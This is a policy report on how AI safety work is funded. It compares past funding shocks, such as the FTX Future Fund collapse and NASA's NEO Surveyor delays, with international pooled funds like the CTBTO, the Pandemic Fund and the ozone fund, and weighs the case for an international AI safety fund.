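The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It launched in February 2022 and said it hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which couldn't repay them because it had secretly lent out much of the money. The fund's staff resigned on November 10 and warned that the fund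 probably couldn't honor many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Besides losing future income, some FTX grantees had to worry about money they had already spent, because US bankruptcy law can let the people who wind up a failed company recover gifts it made before it collapsed. The Alignment Research Center said it would return the $1.25 million it had received. Two charities that shared the name Effective Ventures later agreed to pay FTX's creditors about $27 million, everything they had received from FTX in 2022.

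Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply to it. But it also paused most new commitments to long-term risks while it assessed the effects of the loss, because it now had to cover more of the field alone. So even organizations that had never taken FTX money could find it harder to get a grant that winter.

The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear security was far more orderly. MacArthur made more than $100 million in nuclear grants between 2014 and 2020 and was probably the largest private funder in the field. In 2021 it announced that it would leave, after an evaluation found no realistic way to reach its goal concerning the material used to make nuclear weapons. It gave final grants to help its grantees adjust. Stock markets were rising at the time, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the decision. A foundation with an endowment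 is fairly safe from a collapse like the Future Fund's, but its board can still decide to stop funding a problem, and no other funder has to take over.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialized in small grants to individuals and new projects, shrank before it closed. According to Manifund, it gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but $1.2 million in 2025. The number of grants fell from 100 to 200 a year to 20. In August 2026 its parent organization, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-related work.

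Applicants had some protection this time. The old fund set aside about $2.8 million, mostly for people who had already applied, and Lightcone Commons took over their applications. BlueDot Impact had also begun making small grants, more than 1,200 of them by November 2026. Without these alternatives, the field would have had much less money for newcomers in the same year that its total funding multiplied.

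Announced money may also never arrive. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, announced $20 million a year for AI safety. The plan has since disappeared from the foundation's website and doesn't seem to have gone ahead.

### NEO Surveyor's delays

Government programs face a different danger, because the agency that runs a program usually has other uses for the money. For example, Congress provided about $142 million in fiscal 2022 for NEO Surveyor, the asteroid-hunting telescope, but NASA did not let the project spend most of it, according to the Alliance for Space Development's *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor*, an advocacy document. The project's plan called for $170 million in 2023, but the White House requested $39.9 million.

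The request also moved the launch from 2026 to 2028. The Planetary Society's *NASA's FY 2023 Budget* reports that NASA blamed rising costs elsewhere in planetary science, including those of Mars Sample Return, a project to bring Martian rock to Earth. *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* quotes an official explaining that "we just had to set our priorities". A National Academies survey of planetary science strongly endorsed the telescope that spring, but its recommendations came too late to affect the request.

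In a later paper on the same budget, Dreier (2023) gives a broader explanation. NASA's two large early increases for asteroid searches, proposed for fiscal 2011 and 2014, came when the agency was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. After NASA turned back to the Moon, the search no longer served the agency's other goals and became easy to cut. Dreier's employer campaigns for the telescope, but the timing fits his account. His account suggests that a catastrophe program inside a larger agency is most secure when it also serves the agency's main goal, however dangerous the catastrophe is.

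Congress restored part of the money, and NASA's 2023 spending plan gave the telescope $90 million. Gizmodo's *NASA's Next Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Will Launch Later and Cost More Than Expected* reports that NASA's cost estimate had by then risen from no more than $600 million to $1.2 billion. The two-year delay probably explains only some of the increase. It meant paying engineers for longer, but early estimates for spacecraft are also often too low.

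NEO Surveyor has been much safer from cancellation since December 2022, when NASA formally committed to a cost and a launch date. Dreier (2022), in *NEO Surveyor is confirmed*, called cancellation after that point "vanishingly rare". Partway through 2024, NASA raised the telescope's budget from $209.7 million to $255.7 million. For 2026, Congress provided $300 million, about $34 million more than the White House requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The telescope accounts for most of the recent jump in NASA's funding series.

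### Canceled contracts inside a steady budget

The table shows no fall for BARDA, although 2025 was one of the worst years its vaccine contractors have had. In May the health department canceled a $590 million award that the previous administration had made to Moderna in January for vaccines against bird flu and other possible pandemic strains. In August Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ended 22 mRNA projects. Some of these were only proposals, including ones from Pfizer and Sanofi, and the department let a few nearly finished projects continue.

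US government contracts generally let the government stop work whenever it chooses and pay only for what the contractor has done so far. A vaccine company therefore faces the combined risk that Congress won't provide the money or that the next health secretary won't want its technology.

In the earlier example, a company that saw a 70% chance that the purchase money would be available needed an offer of more than $670 million to start developing a drug. Suppose it also sees a 10% chance that a new administration will reject its technology just before the purchase. Its chance of selling a working drug falls to 63%, and it now needs about $735 million. Because companies would remember the cancellations of 2025, taxpayers would have to pay these higher prices even if no later secretary canceled anything.

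Britain has had a similar reversal in AI funding. In August 2024, a month after winning an election, the Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects that its Conservative predecessor had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers said the previous government had never set aside the money. In June 2025 they promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. UK AISI's budget stayed largely intact through the change of government, perhaps partly because both parties had supported the institute.

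### Cuts that Congress rejected

For fiscal 2026 the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by nearly a quarter and the research account at NIST, the parent agency of the US AI testing center, by roughly 12%. Congress rejected both cuts. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that the final bill passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. The NIST account received $1.25 billion, about $490 million more than the White House wanted.

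That total makes NIST look better protected than it was. Gates and Szakal show that $405 million of it went to projects that members of Congress had chosen for particular places. The laboratories got $844 million, down from $857 million in 2025. Congress saved them from the proposed cut, but their funding didn't keep up with inflation.

Proposed cuts can also do harm before Congress rejects them. Nearly 4,000 NASA employees agreed to leave in 2025 as the administration reduced the federal workforce, and the January 2026 appropriation did not bring them back. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) accuse NASA of following the president's request in 2025 instead of the law, which NASA's leaders denied. The accusation comes from the president's opponents, but the earlier treatment of NEO Surveyor, under a Democratic president, shows that NASA can hold back money Congress intended for a project.

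The bill was also late. The government had shut down on October 1, 2025, for 43 days, the longest shutdown up to then. NASA sent most of its staff home. Federal employees get back pay, but contractors usually have no such right, so a small firm that writes software for a federal laboratory can lose six weeks of income. Shutdowns don't show up in annual figures. A program that receives $10 million in January has the same measured volatility as one that receives it in October, but three months less to spend the money.

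The White House has again asked for a 23% cut to NASA, this time for 2027, according to the Office of Management and Budget. Congress will probably reject most of it, as it did last time. But someone choosing between jobs at a federal laboratory and an AI company can't be sure Congress will do so, and the company can promise a start date.

### Would AI safety money fall with AI share prices?

The money that companies and many donors spend on AI safety depends on how highly investors value technology companies. If AI shares lost half their value, Moskovitz, Tallinn, Schmidt and the OpenAI Foundation would probably all become poorer at once.

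Something similar happened in 2022. Falling technology shares reduced Coefficient's assets, so it cut its planned giving that year to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $500 million to $350 million. FTX collapsed in November, after a long slide in cryptocurrency prices. Falling markets thus contributed to AI safety groups losing one large funder in the same year that another became more cautious.

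Donors who lose wealth don't have to give less. Manifund guesses that the OpenAI Foundation's AI safety giving in 2026 will be about 0.15% of the value of its stake in OpenAI, so the foundation could lose half its wealth and still give the same amount by spending 0.3%. Coefficient's main donors would find this harder, because they are giving roughly $1 billion a year to AI safety alone, probably several percent of their fortune, and they support many other causes. The gifts expected from Anthropic's employees are the most at risk, because a crash could come before many of them are free to sell or give away most of their shares.

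Company budgets are harder to predict because companies don't publish them. AI developers rely on investors to pay for much of their computing power, and a company that can't raise money has to cut spending. In late 2022 and early 2023, when technology companies were laying off thousands of workers, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team and Microsoft laid off a small team that worked on ethics in AI products. Neither team did quite the kind of safety work this report covers, and Microsoft kept other staff who worked on responsible AI. Microsoft was also investing billions of dollars in OpenAI at the time, so lack of money can't have been the main reason it cut the team.

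High share prices don't guarantee generosity either, as the decline of the Frontier Model Forum's fund shows. A crash would probably hurt safety research inside companies, but how much depends on whether managers see that research as an extra or as part of making a product customers will trust.

How much a crash would hurt AI safety also depends on its cause. If investors lost faith because AI had stopped improving, the danger might be growing more slowly too, and the field could manage with less money. If shares fell because an AI system had done serious damage, donors and companies would have less money when safety work was most urgent. The second case is the stronger reason to want some funding that doesn't depend on AI shares.

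Government money is less exposed to a fall in AI shares, which would reduce tax revenue, but NIST and UK AISI are tiny parts of national budgets, and the shock might make legislators more willing to fund them. A levy that raised a fixed total would also be stable, as long as enough companies survived to pay it.

### What softens a shock

A reserve gives an organization time to find new money. If a laboratory spends $10 million a year and loses a donor who paid 40% of its budget, a $6 million reserve would cover the $4 million annual gap and keep it running at full size for 18 months. Donors sometimes dislike reserves because the money seems to sit idle, and new, fast-growing groups rarely have them.

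Multi-year grants spread the loss of a funder over time. If a funder makes three-year grants and a third of them come up for renewal each year, its grantees still receive two-thirds of the old total in the first year after it stops renewing and one-third in the second. With one-year grants, they would get nothing in either year. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has committed €50 million over three to seven years to a new AI safety fund. That averages between about €7 million and €17 million a year, so grantees can't plan around a yearly amount.

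A promised grant also depends on the donor still having the money. The Future Fund's commitments became worthless when FTX failed. A donor can reduce this risk by paying several years of a grant upfront, or by giving the money to a separate organization that holds it for the grantee. But early payment may not protect the recipient if the money turns out to belong to defrauded customers.

An advance appropriation, such as the ten-year reserve Congress created for Project BioShield, is more stable than yearly funding, but Congress can still divert the money to other uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* lists among its questions for Congress whether to keep doing so. After the reserve ended, Congress authorized $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018, according to ASPR, but left the actual funding to annual appropriations. The multi-year estimates of need that health officials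 send to Congress provide even less certainty, because ASPR prepares them without considering competing budget priorities.

The benefit of having separate funders can be calculated. Suppose an organization has five equal funders, and each one's giving has a volatility of 30%. The volatility of the total depends on the correlation between the funders, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if their changes are unconnected:

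| Correlation between the five funders | Volatility of their combined giving |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 1 | 30% |

With a correlation of 1, five funders provide no more stability than one. The correlation between donors whose wealth depends on AI shares is probably somewhere in the middle, since they share a market but make their own decisions. Adding a sixth donor of the same kind would only reduce the 23% to just under 23%. Replacing one of the five with a steady government grant of the same size would reduce it to about 19%, although elections could then affect the organization's funding.

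## Could an international pooled fund pay for AI safety?

A pooled fund could probably pay for some AI safety work. Because it has several donors, its grantees don't depend on one country's elections or the value of one donor's shares. Governments already use such funds to detect nuclear tests and develop vaccines, and Britain has run a small one for AI safety research since 2025. Research is the easiest thing for countries to pay for together, and they would find it much harder to share the cost of testing unreleased models or checking that everyone keeps an AI agreement.

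### Why countries pool money, and why they hold back

Suppose a shared program costs $100 million a year and is worth $30 million a year to each of ten equally rich countries. No country would pay for it alone. If all ten join, each pays $10 million and comes out $20 million ahead. But a country that left would still get the $30 million benefit without paying if the other nine continued, and they probably would, because each would then pay only $11.1 million.

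Countries can keep leaving until four remain. Each of the four pays $25 million and comes out $5 million ahead. If one more left, the remaining three would owe $33.3 million each, more than the program is worth to them, so they would cancel it. So all four stay, and the other six benefit for free. Scott Barrett found a similar pattern in his models of environmental treaties.

German diplomats have called the network that monitors for nuclear tests a "smoke detector" for the world. They pointed out that its earthquake and tsunami warnings also help countries that never signed the test-ban treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*.

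### Dues that members owe

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It will take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In the meantime, a preparatory body in Vienna, known as the CTBTO, builds and runs the monitoring network. All 187 signatories sit on its governing commission, and each owes an assessed contribution, a yearly payment set by a formula based on the one for United Nations dues.

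The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 of 321 planned stations, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Collecting the dues has been harder. The 2025 budget was $139.3 million, part of it in euros. By the end of the year, the CTBTO had received 84.3% of the dollar part, down from 95.4% a year earlier. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 104 countries as having paid in full, including China and Russia, and 20 as having paid in part, including the United States. On August 23, 2026, the United States was on neither list for 2026 dues, so it had apparently paid nothing toward them. It has the largest bill, so it probably accounts for much of the shortfall.

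Members that fall too far behind lose their vote. The United States lost its vote in May 2007, when it owed $38 million and was responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget (The Washington Times, 2007). But losing a vote is a mild penalty for a government that doesn't much care about the decisions.

Members can also underfund a body while paying their dues in full, by refusing to raise them. The CTBTO's members froze its 2026 budget at the 2025 level, which is a cut after inflation. To help cover the gap, they let the CTBTO keep $12.4 million of an old surplus, mostly to maintain aging stations. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) trace this kind of freeze to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors. In the 1980s the group began limiting UN bodies' budget increases to inflation, and it later ruled out increases altogether. Meanwhile the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites,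 was taking on more members and harder inspections, so it came to rely more on voluntary contributions.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, has a support unit that governments have barely funded. The unit began in 2006 with three staff, and in 2022 the members agreed to add a fourth. By comparison, the CTBTO has 325 staff. The convention's nearly 190 members pay by a formula similar to the test-ban treaty's, and its whole budget, including meetings, has been about $2 million a year. In 2018 unpaid dues forced the members to cut short their annual meeting.

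Free riding doesn't fully explain why the unit has so little money. Governments also never agreed to give it a bigger job. The unit's staff organize meetings and collect countries' reports, but they don't inspect anything, because talks on how to verify the ban collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

### Money that donors choose to give

The IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, which NTI helped to launch, depends on voluntary gifts. The IAEA uses the money to train guards and regulators, lend experts and supply equipment to countries that ask for help. Sponsors of a resolution in the US House of Representatives wrote that the agency's nuclear security office relies "almost exclusively on voluntary funding".

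The IAEA's *Contributions* lists 48 member states as donors to the fund since it began, but only 26 donors from 2020 to 2024. Many of them choose what their money buys. Canada has given money for the security of small reactors, radioactive shipments and computer systems, according to the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. Another Canadian gift was partly for Ukrainian nuclear sites. These purposes are sensible, but unpopular ones can go unfunded. In the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), diplomats told the IAEA's board in March that some nuclear security programs still had a significant shortfall. The EU had given nearly €67 million since 2003, or about €3 million a year.

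The Pandemic Fund gives its recipients more say. Governments set it up in November 2022, after COVID-19, to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks, and the World Bank hosts it. Donor governments and recipient countries are equally represented on its board, which also includes philanthropists and civil society groups, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026).

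The Pandemic Fund opened with $1.4 billion in pledges, although campaigners thought poorer countries needed $10.5 billion (Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*). Two years later it was seeking another $2 billion and had pledges for $982 million of it (Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*). By June 2026 its 28 contributors had pledged nearly $3 billion in total, and countries had asked for more than six times what it could grant.

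The Pandemic Fund (2026) claims that its first $1.4 billion in grants "unlocked" another $10.1 billion from recipients' own budgets and other international funders. The $10.1 billion is best read as an upper limit on what the grants added, because some governments would have spent part of the money anyway.

Governments and philanthropists have jointly funded the vaccine fund CEPI since it began in 2017. Its investors have four of the 12 votes on its board, and independent experts have the other eight. In 2022 it raised just over $1.5 billion of the $3.5 billion it wanted, according to Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*. CEPI is asking for $2.5 billion for the five years from 2027, or $500 million a year. That is less than a thousandth of the $700 billion that it cites as the average yearly cost of future pandemics.

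CEPI raised 43% of its target and the Pandemic Fund 49%, while the CTBTO collected 84% of its dollar dues in a bad year. The comparison makes compulsory dues look better than they are, because a fundraising target is what an organization hopes to raise, while an assessed budget is what its members have already agreed to pay. The CTBTO's percentage would be lower if it had asked for everything its stations needed.

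### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund probably has the best record of these funds. Countries signed the protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Poorer countries had caused little of the damage and didn't want to pay extra for substitutes, so in 1990 the members created a fund to cover the difference. If a refrigerator factory would cost $10 million to build with the old chemical and $12 million with a safer one, the fund can pay the extra $2 million.

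Richer countries pay according to their UN dues, and members renegotiate the total every three years. For 2024 to 2026 it was $965 million. Seven richer and seven poorer countries sit on the committee that approves projects. If they can't agree, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither group can outvote the other.

Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the protocol originally covered. The fund helped, but the protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. In the earlier example, a trade penalty of more than $10 million a year would keep all ten countries in the program. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, whereas AI developers have no safe replacement ready for a dangerous system.

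| Fund or body | Who pays | Who decides | Size | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO (nuclear tests) | All signatories, by formula | All signatories | $139.3 million a year | 293 of 321 stations certified; late US payments |
| Biological Weapons Convention | All members, by formula | All members | About $2 million a year | Four posts and no inspections |
| Nuclear Security Fund | Willing donors, often for chosen purposes | The IAEA, within donors' conditions | Gifts from a few thousand euros to over €11 million | Gaps in some programs |
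| Pandemic Fund | Willing governments and philanthropists | Donors and recipients equally | Nearly $3 billion pledged since 2022 | Grants reaching 128 countries; far more demand than money |
| CEPI | Willing governments and philanthropists | Mostly independent experts | $2.5 billion sought for five years | Less than half of its 2022 target |
| Multilateral Fund (ozone) | Richer members, by formula | Richer and poorer members equally | $965 million for three years | About 99% of the chemicals gone |

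### What exists for AI

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the closest thing to an international AI safety fund. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project began in July 2025 with over £15 million and grew to £27 million as more backers joined, including an Australian government institute. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 after outside reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

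OpenAI is one of the few backers to have disclosed its contribution. It gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the £27 million total, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government, but it isn't clear whether the total includes them.

The project has no regular cycle for raising money. When UK AISI announced the grants, it promised another round that summer. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, so researchers who just missed the first round can't count on a second, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*).

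Governments have also linked their testing institutes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and others agreed to form a network to share safety research and standards, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The network started work that November with ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The members have run joint tests to compare their methods, but each pays for its own staff and they have no common budget. At the launch, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, but each funder kept control of its own share.

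United Nations proposals have mostly been about access to AI. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI, which would give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. Current AI, a partnership launched in Paris a year earlier with $400 million from governments, foundations and companies, supports AI projects in the public interest. Either might pay for some safety work, such as training regulators, but their help to countries wouldn't necessarily make frontier models safer. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI's risks and benefits, but the panel doesn't make grants.

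In September 2024, Western and Chinese researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice and called for "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds". They wanted the funds to grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research, which would mean billions of dollars a year. In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, had suggested an international AI Safety Project that would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies building those models. No government has adopted either plan.

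### Who would pay, and by what formula?

A treaty could set each country's contribution using the UN scale, which reflects national income and caps any country's share at 22%. Or a fund could charge countries according to how much of the world's AI computing power they host, which more closely reflects who creates the risk. The table divides a $100 million yearly budget by each method and by an equal mix of the two. The UN shares are rounded from the 2025 to 2027 scale, and the computing shares are invented.

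| Country | UN scale | Computing power (invented) | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $22 million | $70 million | $46 million |
| China | $20 million | $15 million | $17.5 million |
| United Kingdom | $4 million | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| Everyone else | $54 million | $14 million | $34 million |

Charging by computing power seems fairer, but it makes the fund depend heavily on one country. If the United States stopped paying, the fund would lose 22% of its budget under the UN scale and 46% under the mix. The US record with the CTBTO makes that a serious risk, so a cap on each country's share would be worth having even though it would undercharge the biggest developer.

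Voluntary funds have this problem too. The United States supplies 33% of the money for the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria (Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*). When the Trump administration said it would cut its support for Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, Gavi raised a little over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted (Devex's *Gavi pledges fall short about $2.9B as US pulls out*).

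### Could companies give, and who would vote?

Company money would make the fund bigger but might influence what it studies. OpenAI says its gift to the Alignment Project did not affect which projects were chosen. This is believable because reviewers were already assessing proposals, and the extra money let the project fund more of them. But a company can decide whether to give again after seeing the results. A fund could limit that influence by capping company money at, say, 20% of the total, refusing gifts with conditions and keeping company staff off the selection panel.

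Even without companies, conflicts of interest can arise because the field is small. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won one of the grants. This doesn't show favoritism, because the advisory board has no role in the selection process UK AISI describes. But an international fund would need a published rule on when advisers must step aside.

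Voting could work as it does in the ozone fund, with countries that host frontier AI companies in one group and all other countries in the other. The yearly plan would need a majority in each group, and scientists would choose the individual grants. The host countries could then block research for embarrassing their companies only if most of them agreed. But if the United States and China were the only members of their group, each could veto the plan.

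### Would China join?

China has taken part in comparable international efforts. It pays its CTBTO dues and hosts monitoring stations, including the only one certified in 2025. It also contributed to the Nuclear Security Fund between 2020 and 2024. The ozone fund's founders set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol, which both did.

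AI is a harder case because the United States and China see it as a source of economic and military power. Many safety methods also make a model more useful, so either government might object to paying for its rival's research. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which would make it difficult to share computing power. The nuclear comparison also makes an AI fund look a little more feasible than it is. The United States, Russia and China had all stopped testing by the time they signed the treaty in 1996, so they gave up little by accepting the monitoring network.

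A fund could start without China and let it join later. China's absence would matter little for research, which Chinese developers could still read, but it could cause an agreement to limit certain systems to fail.

### What should the fund buy?

Research is the natural place to start, because results can be published and a country can contribute without revealing anything about its own models. The Alignment Project's average grant was about £450,000 ($600,000), so $100 million a year would pay for about 165 similar projects.

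Testing is harder, because the results can contain trade secrets or dangerous details. The IAEA offers a partial model by sending foreign experts, at a government's invitation, to review how well the country protects its nuclear sites. The IAEA says these experts visited six countries in 2024, including the United States and Japan. An AI fund could offer similar reviews of how well a developer guards its models against theft, but a government or company with something to hide could choose not to invite them.

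Verification, or checking that others are keeping an agreement, would be the most valuable service between rivals, but nobody yet knows how to do it for AI. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so a seismic station can detect it from another country without permission. Outsiders can spot a large data center from its buildings and power supply, but they can't see whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

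A fund could pay for verification research now, before there is any treaty to verify, much as the CTBTO built its monitoring network before its own treaty came into force. Running the CTBTO costs less than twice as much as running UK AISI, so a permanent verification body wouldn't have to be very expensive by the AI industry's standards. Private funding has started on a small scale. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting frontier AI companies to begin inspecting each other's security under independent supervision.

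### Could it act fast enough?

International funds are often slow. The Pandemic Fund planned to take applications for its third round from March 2025 (World Bank, *The Pandemic Fund announces third round of funding*) and chose the 20 winners on February 12, 2026 (Pandemic Fund, 2026). A project on a particular AI model could be out of date after an 11-month wait.

But the same fund moved much faster in an emergency. In May 2026 its board released up to $220.6 million for an Ebola outbreak 12 days after the World Health Organization declared an emergency, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026). It could act quickly because it already had the money and a special procedure for spending it. CEPI was faster still with COVID-19, announcing its first vaccine projects on January 23, 2020, a week before the emergency declaration. An AI fund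 could keep some money for urgent work, such as investigating a serious incident, and let a small panel release it within days.

The fund would also need a reserve in case a large member stopped paying. A reserve equal to one year's budget would cover the US share under the UN scale for about four and a half years. But members would first have to pay in an extra $100 million, and governments that freeze the budgets of existing bodies may not want to do that.

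## Does the present mix of funders get the necessary work done?

Funders cover some of the work well and leave other parts almost untouched. An international fund would add money to a field whose largest donor, Coefficient Giving, says it is short of staff rather than money. But Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the US testing center needs about ten times its present budget. Both can be right because they are talking about different tasks.

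### Who pays for each task?

The table splits AI safety into six tasks and pairs each with a similar job in asteroid defense, biodefense or nuclear security.

| Task | Who pays in AI | Nearest equivalent, and who pays | State of the work in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Companies and philanthropists, with smaller government programs | Asteroid surveys and deflection studies: NASA | Best funded, with several payers for similar work |
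| Independent testing | Governments, for CAISSI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office; philanthropists, for METR | Reactor inspections: mostly industry, through compulsory fees | Several testers, but only the EU can demand access |
| Standards | Mostly governments, with some help from companies and donors | Rules for testing drugs: taxpayers and drug companies | Young, and mostly voluntary outside the EU |
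| Incident response | The company involved, and donors to outside investigators | Emergency teams for a stolen or homemade bomb: the US Energy Department | Improvised each time |
| Defenses for the public | OpenAI, its foundation and government cybersecurity agencies | Drug purchases and the national stockpile: US taxpayers | Large pledges with few published details |
| International verification | A few donors | Stations that detect nuclear tests: treaty members, through dues | Early research only |

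Taxes, compulsory fees or treaty dues pay for all six equivalents. Much of the money for AI safety is voluntary, so a task gets done only if some payer chooses to fund it.

Verification has the largest funding gap. A company gains little by helping governments check up on it, and governments rarely pay to monitor a treaty they haven't negotiated. Incident response is a less obvious gap. After a breach, a company has a strong incentive to repair its systems but much less incentive to pay someone to publish what went wrong. Outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face breach because donors already funded them and OpenAI gave them access. No public body has a team and a budget ready to investigate the next breach.

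Companies and government institutes all test whether models help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but few test whether models manipulate people. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, reports that Google is the only major developer whose published safety framework tracks manipulation as a formal capability.

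The EU AI Office has to enforce rules that cover manipulation, but Founders Pledge says the office lacks the capacity to do so. Donors gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, another nonprofit, to develop tests for the office before its enforcement powers began in August. Founders Pledge has a reason to make its own grants sound necessary. The office also buys some technical help itself, so the gifts probably added to its budget rather than replacing it. Still, the office can fine the world's richest companies and was relying partly on donations to identify violations.

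Research, by contrast, has overlapping funders, though this may not be a problem. FAR.AI has at least five, but funders who share one laboratory's costs aren't paying for the same work twice. Waste occurs when separate teams unknowingly do the same work. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, dozens of safety organizations each followed the news and wrote their own response. According to Founders Pledge, they missed opportunities and contradicted one another in public. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs coordination groups for about 130 organizations.

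Repeating a test can help because a second tester may catch the first one's mistake. But testers don't record the conditions, so the same model can get different scores on the same test, and nobody can tell whether the cause is a mistake or a difference in method. A $63,000 grant is paying for a public dashboard that puts results in a common format, which CAISSI has adopted. That is very little money by the field's standards, but the dashboard still needed a donor.

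### The case for more public money

Obernolte made his case at a House hearing on July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the breach. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) quotes him saying the center's true needs would be "closer to $100 million a year". The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, while the systems it tests became far more capable.

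Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", but did not name a sum. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, had already backed a larger figure. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money, according to an Associated Press story carried by La Nación. A tester rarely has the support of both parties and of a company it tests.

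The government funds related goals more generously. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposes $414.2 million, more than 40 times CAISSI's budget, for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls and belongs to the same department. On the day of the hearing, Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported a far bigger commitment to using AI in science. CAISSI's budget is small because Congress and successive administrations have given it a low priority.

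Donors can't easily fill this gap. They can pay METR's salaries, but they can't give its staff security clearances or let them see what the Energy Department knows about bomb design. The weak point in Obernolte's case is the $100 million figure. Nobody has published a list of what the center would do with that money, and it completed more than 40 evaluations on a tenth of it.

### Money waiting for people

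Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy grants at Coefficient, thinks AI safety is short of grantmakers. He wrote in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find projects. Coefficient often hires fewer grantmakers than planned. In May it extended a hiring deadline because too few people had applied, and it had already closed a call for proposals to free up staff.

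Some of the work he wants to fund has no organization to do it. His examples include a credible scorecard of AI companies, technology for verifying agreements, and more specialized auditors. To create such an organization, Coefficient's staff have to identify the gap, find a founder and help the founder get started, which takes far more time per dollar than judging an application. A related post, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, advertised for recruiters whose only job would be to find such founders, and predicted that even those jobs would attract too few qualified applicants.

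Other funders have had similar trouble. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt Sciences had named no successor by November 1, according to Manifund. It had also announced no winners from its three 2026 calls for proposals, two of which were due to finish in the summer, though his departure may not have caused the delay.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted Muehlhauser's account in a comment. That fund's part-time recommenders give away millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Alexander reasoned that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop. Muehlhauser replied that most of the new staff time would go into strategy and starting organizations, which can't be done by waiting for applications.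 This is a good answer for tasks that nobody has taken on, but it is less convincing for established groups, some of which were waiting for Coefficient's staff to review them.

Small projects do run short of money. The grantmaking.ai grant round had $1 million and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33, at about $30,000 each. Some of the others may have found funding since, because a larger fund, Lightcone Commons, imports applications from the same site. UK AISI's Alignment Project funded 60 of the 101 proposals it shortlisted, though it probably rejected some of the other 41 on quality.

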